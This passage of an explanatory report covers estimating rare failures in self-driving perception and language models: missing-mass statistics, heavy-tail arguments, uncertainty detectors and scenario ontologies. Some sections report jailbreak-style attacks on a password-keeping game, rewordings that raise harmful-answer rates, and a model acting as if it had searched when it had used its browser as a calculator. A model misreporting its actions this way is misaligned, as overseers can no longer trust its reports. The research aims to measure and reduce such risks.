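where n is now the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual objects, and 400 of them were the only one of their kind. The next unusual object then has a probability of about 400/10,000, or 4 percent, of being something new. The reasoning is that if the fleet had recorded the same objects in a random order, the last one would have been new only if it was one of those 400.

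*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. With 10,000 independent observations, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If a fleet labels every animal "animal", its first kangaroo doesn't count as a new kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the movement's intensity raised it to 78.

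With a still finer division, Pal and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They interpret the match as evidence of a general problem, but with so few admissions and so many codes, few diagnoses could have reached five examples anyway.

### Koopman's two systems

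Koopman's slides use a hypothetical comparison to show why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Two cars each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles, so testing each car for a billion miles produces about 1,000 surprises per car.

The first car has 100 kinds of surprises, and each kind occurs once per 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times, and the chance that they miss at least one kind is about 0.5 percent. If they fix everything they see, the car should have no surprises left.

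The second car's surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles. The expected number of kinds that turn up in the test is

100,000 × (1 − exp(−0.01)) ≈ 995,

or about 1 percent. Fixing those leaves about 99,005 kinds, so the car meets a surprise every 100 billion / 99,005 miles, or every 1.01 million miles. The engineers have fixed nearly a thousand faults and the car is hardly any safer. To double the original interval they would need to find half of the kinds, which would take about 69 billion miles.

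The second car's surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that many individually rare events together make up a large share of the total. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

The engineers could tell from their records which car they have. About 990 of the second car's surprises would be of a kind seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be 99 percent. For the first car, the estimate would be close to zero.

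*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), also by Koopman, recommends a related measure, how often new edge cases turn up. It warns that a million miles without a new one doesn't mean the team has found them all. By the rule of three, new cases could still turn up as often as once every 333,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet three a day.

### What the comparison assumes

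The calculation assumes that surprises are independent, but many are not. Koopman, Kane and Black list floods, blizzards, clock changes and Halloween costumes, which can affect many cars at once. Koopman has since added power cuts, during which many robotaxis may need help from remote assistants at the same time.

Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each drive 50,000 miles a year, and once every ten years the city floods and each car meets one flooded street. That averages one encounter per 500,000 miles. According to the formula, a year of testing would be practically certain to include some encounters. In reality, there is a 90 percent chance that it includes none, because the city floods in only one year out of ten. Testing in other cities would help, but adding more cars in the same city would not. When a flood does come, all 1,000 cars may meet it before anyone can change the software.

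Every kind of surprise a car meets is also equally frequent in the comparison, but a real car probably meets a mixture of common and rare kinds. If half of its surprises came from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as in Koopman's two examples, a billion miles of testing would raise the average interval between surprises from 1 million to 2.02 million miles. A second billion would raise it only to 2.04 million. Koopman's rule of thumb is that the most common 10 percent of edge cases cause 90 percent of the problems. Fixing all of those would lengthen the interval tenfold, and progress would then slow sharply.

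Finally, Koopman assumes that every fix works and removes exactly one kind of surprise. Fixes can fail, as the retraining of Waymo's cars for school buses shows. If one fix in five failed on the first car, 20 kinds of surprise would remain, and the car would still meet one every 5 million miles.

But a fix can also help with more than one kind, which seems to merit more attention than it gets. Suppose the second car's 100,000 kinds form 1,000 groups of 100, and a fix for one member works for its whole group. A billion miles of driving would then reveal 63 percent of the groups, and fixing them would raise the interval to 2.7 million miles. After three billion miles, the interval would be 20 million miles. The heavy-tail argument therefore depends on how well fixes generalise as well as on how many strange things exist. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* accepts that generalising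 from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

### Does driving really have a heavy tail?

Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and in 2026 he still described edge cases as "expected" to have a heavy tail. His main evidence is the industry's experience. He argues that companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realised there are too many edge cases to catch them all, and that they use remote assistants to handle the rest.

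This suggests a heavy tail, but a car might also need help because it handles a few common situations badly. Better evidence would be a count of new kinds of surprise per million miles, using the same categories throughout. If the count stayed high after hundreds of millions of miles, the tail would be heavy for practical purposes. No company seems to have published one.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some data on how often difficult scenes occur. It presents a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 20-second clips, selected for being rare and challenging. The researchers first defined categories such as construction zones, cut-ins, and animals or debris on the road. They then searched the driving logs using rules, for example for cyclists losing control nearby, and used the language model Gemini to search for particular unusual objects.

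Software found that 6,888 of 6,391,012 sampled miles, or about 0.1 percent, met the criteria. Human reviewers kept 30 percent of those, which left about 0.03 percent of the total. That is roughly one mile in 3,100, or about four miles a year for a person who drives 12,000. If each scene lasts a tenth of a mile, a car would meet one about every 310 miles.

These figures measure how much driving fits Waymo's criteria. They don't show whether the tail is heavy, because a search based on a list of kinds of corner cases can't reveal how many kinds the list leaves out. They also aren't failure rates, since a good driving system may handle most of the scenes correctly.

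Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored highest, with its top tenth of scenes averaging about 93. But the model was also instructed to consider complexity and risk, and it rated the scenes from video without data on how often such scenes occur, so the ratings are better evidence that the scenes look difficult than that they are rare.

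### Rare in the world, in the data and for the fleet

"Rare" can refer to how often a scene occurs per mile driven, how often it appears in a dataset, or how often a fleet encounters it. Suppose a certain kind of accident scene occurs on average once per 10 million miles of driving. A dataset covering one million miles has about a 90 percent chance of containing no example, but a fleet that drives two million miles a day will encounter one every five days on average.

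A dataset can also overrepresent rare scenes. WOD-E2E contains only scenes that make up 0.03 percent of driving, so a developer has to correct for that selection before using it to estimate how often a car will fail on the road.

The gap between testing and use is even larger for language models. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can still occur thousands of times a day.

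### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability of the unwanted answer the query's elicitation probability, p. The randomness helps this kind of research, because p shows how close each query came to causing a failure, even if none occurred in the test.

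Their method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and rely on the fact that, for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test and extended to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

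If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹, or one failure in ten attempts, for the riskiest of 100,000, even if no query failed during the test.

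Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low understate the risk, and this happened in 34 percent of cases, against 72 percent for the simpler method.

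Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with freely generated answers, the method's predictions of when the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

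### When the test sample lacks a rare kind

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on toxic messages from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

They identify two possible reasons. The scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test may lack a rare and especially risky kind of input. They created the second problem in a game where a model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model, so a test sample of 44 prompts had about an 87 percent chance of containing none. A line fitted to a sample without these attacks describes only the ordinary prompts. Koopman's second car presents the same difficulty. A better curve can't solve it, because the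 common inputs may contain no information about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the highest scores in a large set of inputs fall on the line extrapolated from a small set. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about 3 on the real users' messages. The largest model they trained this way had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

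### Measuring small probabilities directly

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting the worst query from measuring the probability of one particular failure. Testers can measure that probability by simply repeating the query, but *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* estimates that this takes around a million samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

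*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how many harmful responses a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 percent of the requests.

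Researchers can reduce the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for the alteration when counting those answers. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The results matched those of repeatedly sampling the original model, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

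Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst of 25 rewordings. A tester who treats all the rewordings as one kind of case and tries only one of them could badly underestimate the risk.

They also report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen queries. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random into a test set and a deployment set, so nearly every query in the deployment set reworded a request already in the test set. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for entirely new kinds of request.

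### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids unrealistic test queries by using real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the release, they compared these predictions with the model's actual behavior.

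OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to be able to reduce.

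For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. But it beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the kinds a developer most needs to know about before a release.

The method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the risky conversations and then correcting for it, as Angell and colleagues do with risky answers, but acknowledge that this may not be enough if a new model can do things that the old conversations give it no opportunity to do.

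## Detection experiments: can a model's uncertainty reveal its corner cases?

To find the images on which a model fails, and not just forecast how often it will fail, developers can label recordings and compare the labels with the model's answers. But a fleet records far more than people can label, so several research groups have tried to use the model's own uncertainty to find these images. They are most interested in epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, because new training data should help with failures of that kind.

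### Four ways to estimate missing knowledge

A single probability of 0.5 can come from ignorance or from noise, as with the Swahili word and the coin. Researchers mostly use four methods to get more information:

- **Dropout passes.** Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. If developers leave it on afterwards, each pass over the same image uses a slightly different network and can give a different answer.
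- **Ensembles.** Developers train several networks, typically five, on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on images that resemble the training data and may disagree on others.
- **Evidential networks.** The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and its uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the total evidence. For two classes, amounts of 1 and 1 give an uncertainty of 1, while 50 and 50 give 0.02. The predicted probability is 50 percent both times, but in the second case the network has plenty of evidence that such images are ambiguous.
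- **Distance in feature space.** Developers compare the image's internal features with those of the training images. A long distance or a low density suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

The first two methods are slow, since 100 dropout passes take about 100 times as long as one. The last two need only a single pass.

If a method measures missing knowledge, its uncertainty estimate should fall as the training set grows. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compares several methods in this way on small artificial datasets. The uncertainty from ensembles fell clearly, while the uncertainty from dropout fell in classification but stayed about the same in regression.

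Feature distances have a different weakness, called feature collapse, in which a network gives unrelated images nearly the same features, as with the trailer and the road surface earlier. A common remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. In practice, this helps keep the features of different inputs apart.

### Splitting the disagreement

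When a method gives several answers, developers can split the total uncertainty into two parts using entropy. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probability. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the individual passes, and the epistemic part is what remains:

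epistemic = H(average p) − average H(p).

The table applies this to four invented sets of passes for the robotaxi images used earlier, with two possible outcomes for the trailer.

| Image | Probability of "obstacle" in four passes | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant blur | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Green-shirted pedestrian | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
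| Trailer, passes disagree | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Trailer, passes agree | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

All four passes give the blur even odds, so its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. In the third row, each pass gives a near-certain prediction, but the predictions conflict, so the uncertainty is almost entirely epistemic.

The last row shows the confident mistake that the weighted loss also failed to handle. The model has learned nothing about this type of trailer, but every pass produces the same mistake, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero and running more passes wouldn't help.

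### Sorting detections by how much they vary

In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker and three colleagues tested whether this kind of variation can reveal a model's mistakes. They used Mask R-CNN, a standard network that gives each object a class, a box and an outline called a mask. They ran it 10 or 100 times per image with a dropout rate of 20 percent, then grouped the boxes by position so that each group should correspond to one object.

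They sorted the detections by class and by overlap with a real object, measured as intersection over union:

| Overlap | Right class | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Correct | Classification corner case |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Localisation corner case | Localisation and classification corner case |
| Below 0.1 | False positive | False positive |

This sorting requires labels. For new, unlabeled images, the team calculated a set of criteria from the variation within each group. Some criteria describe the two highest class scores, and others describe how much the edges of the box or the area of the mask vary. For a truck with a trailer, for example, the masks were consistent along the left side of the cab but differed at the boundary between the truck and the trailer. Other criteria measure how well the box and the mask match.

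A second program then learned to predict the category from these criteria. The team tried five standard types of program and rated them by F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most members of a category and raises few false alarms. The best type scored 0.50 with 10 passes and 0.45 with 100. It scored 0.58 on an ordinary Mask R-CNN without dropout. For that version, the researchers turned off the step that removes overlapping boxes, so that each object could have several boxes to compare.

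These scores are modest. If the average weights each category by how common it is, a program that called every detection correct would already score about 0.40 on the driving images with 10 passes. The main difficulty was separating poorly placed boxes from false positives, which is understandable because a box with an overlap of 0.11 counts as a corner case and one with 0.09 doesn't.

The experiments used two very different datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and nuImages (driving scenes), yet the best scores on both are identical to two decimal places. This coincidence is so odd that the second dataset should count for little as confirmation until someone repeats the test.

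The best result also came from variation among the boxes of a single network, without dropout. The experiment therefore supports the idea that variation helps find poor detections, but it is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty in particular does.

### Objects the model misses

If no pass returns a box for a pedestrian, there are no scores, edges or masks to compare. The team lists missed objects as a category but cannot detect them.

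The nuImages test set contains 136,074 labelled objects. With 10 passes, the model missed 18,542 of them, more than the 17,223 detections in all three corner case categories combined. With 100 passes, it still missed 14,765.

More passes help because a group of boxes can form even if only a few passes find the object. But they also produce more boxes where there is no object. False positives rose from 63,025 with 10 passes to 76,434 with 100, and the team suspects this is why the F1 score fell.

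Finding missed objects requires a source of information besides the detector's own boxes. An early attempt was the score that Bolte and colleagues proposed in 2019, which builds on their comparison of predicted and real camera images. Besides the network that predicts the images, a second one assigns a class to every pixel. The score adds up the squared prediction errors:

ε′ = Σ e(i)² · (1 − h(i)/(H − 1)).

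Here e(i) is the prediction error at pixel i, h(i) is the pixel's height above the bottom row, and H is the number of rows. The weight given to an error falls from one in the bottom row to zero in the top row, because objects low in the image are usually closer to the car. The formula also sets the error to zero for anything other than a person or a vehicle.

In a demonstration video from Stuttgart, a woman who suddenly crossed the street in a bend received the highest score. Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure how many the method missed or how often it raised false alarms. They also rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. When developers do this within a single recording, its most surprising frame always scores 1, even if nothing unusual happens.

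The score doesn't solve the problem of missed objects either, because it relies on the second network to recognise people. If that network labels a pedestrian's shirt as vegetation, the formula discards the prediction error for the shirt.

### Retraining on the selected images

Heidecker's team also tested whether the detected corner cases make good training data. They divided the nuImages training set into four equal parts and trained a model on the first. They ran this model on the second part, added every image in which their program found at least one corner case to the training data, and trained again. They repeated this for the remaining two parts.

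After four cycles, the model performed better than a baseline trained on the whole training set, even though it had trained on about 6,000 (roughly 10 percent) fewer images.

This is encouraging, but the selection excluded few images because the program found a corner case in almost every one. A comparison with a random 90 percent of the images would show whether the choice of images mattered. The difference could also be due to chance or to the training in stages, and the team left statistical consistency to future work. They suggest requiring at least two corner cases per image, which might reduce the training data by 30 percent or more.

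Missed objects are a problem here too. If an image shows a single pedestrian and the model returns no box, the program finds no corner case and leaves the image out of the training data. The method can therefore discard the images the model would learn most from.

### Comparing whole images with the training data

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether a model can recognise that an entire scene is unfamiliar. They trained two segmentation networks, U3HS and Prior2Former, on Cityscapes, a collection of clear-weather street scenes from 50 cities. They then tried to distinguish Cityscapes images from images of other places and conditions.

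The experiments compared two kinds of score: the density of the image's averaged features under the training data, and the average uncertainty over all pixels. The reported metric is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gives 100.

| Test images | Feature density | Average pixel uncertainty, U3HS | Average pixel uncertainty, Prior2Former |
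|---|---|---|---|
| Indian roads | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Another driving dataset (A2D2) | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Cityscapes with rain | 99.1 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 84.5 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

The density figures are for a mixture of bell-shaped curves. Using the distance to the 50th-nearest training image gave almost the same results, including 85.1 in fog.

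The average pixel uncertainty was worse than guessing in seven of ten tests. Schmidt and colleagues point out that averaging hides where the uncertainty is. If an unknown object covers 0.5 percent of an image and has an uncertainty of 0.9, while everything else has 0.1, the average rises only from 0.1 to 0.104.

U3HS's score of 9.5 means that it was usually *less* uncertain on Indian roads than on the kind of street it was trained on. Averaging could explain a score close to 50, but not one this low. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the result to poor calibration, because neither network was trained on unfamiliar data. Developers can't simply reverse the score, since that would turn Prior2Former's 70.2 on Indian roads into 29.8.

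Schmidt and colleagues use pixel uncertainty to find individual objects, and it seems useful for this. In example images, both networks highlighted a frisbee and a bear, classes missing from their training data.

The high density results need some caution, because a score can respond to differences that don't matter for driving. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that different cameras may explain why the result for rain was slightly lower than the results for datasets recorded elsewhere. If so, the score may be partly detecting the change of camera in the Indian images. The table also doesn't show how well the networks segmented those images, so it shows how well the score detects unfamiliar scenes, not failures.

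### Fog that matters and fog that doesn't

For fog, Schmidt and colleagues did compare detection with the harm to the model. The AUROC of 84.5 in the table is the average over three densities of artificial fog. It was 67.8 in the lightest fog (visibility of about 600 metres), 87.2 in the middle one (about 300 metres) and 98.5 in the densest (about 150 metres).

The networks' segmentation scores fell at the same time, from 75.8 to 73.6 and then 68.5 percent for Prior2Former, and from 58.8 to 56.2 and then 51.9 percent for U3HS. The detector was thus best at recognising the fog that lowered the scores most. Developers would want this, but three densities of one kind of artificial fog are not much evidence for a general rule.

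A segmentation score averaged over many images is also a crude measure of harm, because it hardly changes if a light haze makes the model miss one distant pedestrian. Light fog may therefore be more dangerous than it appears from these averages, and the density score detects it less well than denser fog.

To test an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar scene, Schmidt and colleagues added the same fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road. U3HS's average precision at finding the obstacles fell from 55.8 percent without fog to about 50 percent in the two denser fogs. At a setting that found 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, its false alarm rate rose from 26 percent to 45 percent even in the lightest fog.

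Prior2Former's average precision rose from 66.6 to 69.6 percent in the densest fog. This may be because fog hides distant clutter that would otherwise cause false alarms, but the experiment didn't test this. The density score recognised the fog less reliably than before, with AUROCs of 60.5, 70.3 and 88.2 for the three densities.

Because the two networks reacted so differently to the same images, developers should test the combination on their own model. Detecting strange objects matters most in fog, but a detector that works in clear weather may fail there.

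### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The entropy formula always produces two numbers, but they may not correspond to ignorance and noise. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared the two numbers on ImageNet for twelve methods, including dropout and ensembles. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high value for one nearly always had a high value for the other.

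Some correlation between estimates of unfamiliarity and ambiguity is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer examples of the kinds of image that are ambiguous. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They separated the two much better by combining unrelated methods, a feature distance for unfamiliarity and an ordinary network's confidence for ambiguity, which had a correlation of only 0.15.

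In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain how separating epistemic uncertainty from noise can go wrong. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same systematic error, they don't disagree, so the epistemic estimate stays low. A network that also estimates the noise in its data will count the error as noise. Suppose every network underestimates a distance by 3 metres, and the true noise has a variance of 1. The estimated noise variance is 1 + 3² = 10, and the disagreement is zero. A developer would conclude that more training can't help, although the 3-metre error comes entirely from the model.

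More recent results are somewhat better. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* tests 17 methods on artificial problems whose true uncertainties could be calculated. The true values of the two kinds of uncertainty were themselves correlated, at 0.42. Ordinary ensembles and dropout added little or no mixing beyond that when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers. They mixed the two more under a definition that includes systematic error, as Jiménez and colleagues would expect.

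The estimates' correlation with the true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and with the true aleatoric uncertainty from 0.42 to 0.86. Spectral normalisation improved methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features but made no difference to ensembles or dropout. All of these tests involved predicting numbers from tables of data, so the results may not carry over to street scenes.

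A model can also be designed from the start to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to learn from prediction errors and another to learn from ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five test collections without making the predictions worse. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar result, in which disagreement within an ensemble tracked the model's errors and a separately learned estimate tracked the ambiguity of the input.

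These designs seem promising, but training on ambiguity requires data that show it, such as several people's labels for the same image. A driving dataset with one label per object doesn't contain this information.

A paper on language-model agents, also called *Position* (2025), recommends dropping the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and choosing whichever score works best for the task. This is good advice for deciding when a car should slow down, but it is less useful for deciding what to repair, because that depends on which type of uncertainty the model has.

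### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not identify every unfamiliar object. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7 percent. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that would have distinguished them.

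Models are also uncertain about some ordinary images, such as the many ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and have more than one correct label. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images.

More training data can make detection worse, as it did in an experiment with three classes: aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grows, fewer versions of the model remain plausible, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty shrinks everywhere, including for classes that are not in the training data. The lower estimate is misleading because the real uncertainty about those classes need not shrink with it, as Young's hidden coin shows.

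Li and colleagues found that training a model on strange images as well, so that it learns to be uncertain about them, helped with many unknown classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects with a changed appearance. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the new objects resembled the examples in that class. The researchers mention automated driving as an area where the unfamiliar objects are different each time.

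Li and colleagues conclude that these methods are fundamentally unsuited to detecting data from another distribution. The methods could still be useful for finding corner cases, which is a different task. A mistake such as labelling a dog as a cat should raise an alarm, but an Indian street that the model segments correctly needn't. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods predicted which answers were wrong about as well as an ordinary network's confidence did. Developers should therefore check whether that confidence is good enough before running 100 passes per image.

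### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can describe what is unusual about a scene instead of just giving it a number. Waymo's researchers already used one, Gemini, in their search for WOD-E2E scenes.

Manalu and colleagues tested 25 video language models on their dashcam clips. Every clip shows a corner case, so the test measures how well a model understands an unusual event that somebody has already found. A test of detection would also need many ordinary clips. If one clip in 3,000 shows a corner case and a model wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it raises about 30 false alarms for each corner case in the set. The same calculation applies to every score described above.

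A vision-language model could provide the outside information that a detector lacks. If it describes a pedestrian where the detector has returned no box, developers have a candidate for a missed object. However, what it flags as unusual depends on its own training. It might well flag a fire engine but not a tram, even if the car's model was trained on fire engines and never on trams.

### From a score to a cause

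Developers can treat a high epistemic score as a prediction that similar training images will help, and test that prediction by adding some. If the model still fails on new images of the same kind, a lack of examples was not the whole problem. The four-cycle experiment came close to such a test. It found fewer corner cases after each cycle, but the total doesn't show whether the failures the program had flagged were the ones that disappeared.

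A high aleatoric score needs a different check, because it can come from a systematic error in the model as well as from noise in the image. The simplest check is to look at the image. If a person can easily see the pedestrian, noise is unlikely to be the main cause, and a better model should detect her.

Neither kind of score shows what in the image caused the difficulty. An Indian street may get a low density because of the camera, the light, the vegetation or the vehicles. As with the green shirt, developers can only find out which one matters by changing the suspected features and running the model again.

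## Case analyses: explaining a failure and reproducing it

Changing a suspected feature and running the model again can show that the feature matters, but not why the model reacts to it. The test also works only if the failure happens again when nothing has changed. Developers can therefore succeed at tracing, explaining or reproducing a failure without the other two, and each takes different records:

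- To trace a failure to a feature of the input, they need the original sensor data or text, the model's output, and copies of the input in which only that feature differs.
- To explain why the model reacts to the feature, they usually need its internal weights or its training data, so they have to know exactly which version failed.
- To reproduce the failure, they need everything that influenced the output. For a car, this includes the preceding camera frames, the map and the software settings. For a language model, it includes the earlier conversation, any hidden instructions, and the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices.

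Some systems behave differently from run to run even under the same settings, so the record should also state how often the failure recurs.

### Descriptions that software can read

A note such as "missed pedestrian, low sun" is useful to a colleague, but a program can't rebuild the scene from it. Bogdoll and colleagues sketched a more formal description for a photograph with glare. It gives the level (physical) and type (global outlier), then lists winter, a low sun over the road, poor visibility, an oncoming vehicle, and a pedestrian ahead crossing from left to right. In another example, a pedestrian briefly disappears from view. Her entry stays in the description with "visible" changed from true to false, whereas a description based only on the image where she is hidden would have left her out.

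Bogdoll and colleagues want to use such descriptions to search recordings, measure what the training data cover, create test scenes and tell a car which sensor to rely on. This is difficult because existing scenario languages describe traffic but not what makes it hard for a model, and because no established method existed for writing the descriptions automatically. The paper poses research questions and doesn't test any of its proposals.

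The scenario languages are well developed. OpenDRIVE describes the road, including its lanes and signals, and OpenSCENARIO describes who does what and when. An ontology adds a formal vocabulary of categories and the relations between them, which lets software infer, for example, that a food truck is a truck.

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* combines these tools. Its general ontology has 100 classes and 67 ready-made entries, such as a standard car with cameras. The fog scenario needed only 27 new entries, including a trigger that creates the fog once the car has travelled a set distance. Software converts the result to OpenSCENARIO, and the driving simulator CARLA runs it. Users can also merge scenarios. One merged scenario puts a crowd of runners in front of the car and an erratic cyclist in the opposite lane.

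All ten scenarios could use only objects already in CARLA, and camera faults such as dead pixels needed separate scripts that someone had to start by hand. The demonstration showed that the descriptions produce working scenes, but it didn't test a detector or a driving system in them, so it didn't reproduce any failures.

### From expert knowledge to dataset queries

*A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline* (Tülleners, Moers and colleagues, 2023) includes a detector. Experts list situations they expect to be difficult in a spreadsheet, with a cause and the affected sensors. A script adds these to an ontology from an earlier German research project, and someone describes each scene in the ontology's terms. A traffic jam, for example, is described as at least ten vehicles travelling in the same direction as a slow-moving test car. After a user maps the ontology's terms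 to a dataset's labels, another script finds the matching objects.

The team tried seven situations on the nuScenes validation set, which contains 122,778 labelled objects. The queries returned about 32,000 of them. CenterFusion, a detector that uses a camera and radar, missed 57 percent of the selected objects on average.

This result is weak evidence that the experts picked out unusually hard objects, because the paper doesn't report how many of the other objects CenterFusion missed. Tülleners and colleagues expected a figure of around 50 percent because the detector performs poorly on nuScenes in general.

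It is also weak evidence about causes. Two of the seven situations were lidar reflections and weakened radar signals, both due to rain. The only usable information in nuScenes was the word "rain" in short scene descriptions, so both queries returned the same objects. CenterFusion doesn't use lidar, yet every object it missed in those scenes counted as a confirmed case of the lidar problem.

The query for people in wheelchairs found nothing. This may be the most useful result, because it shows that developers can't use this data to test whether a detector recognises wheelchair users.

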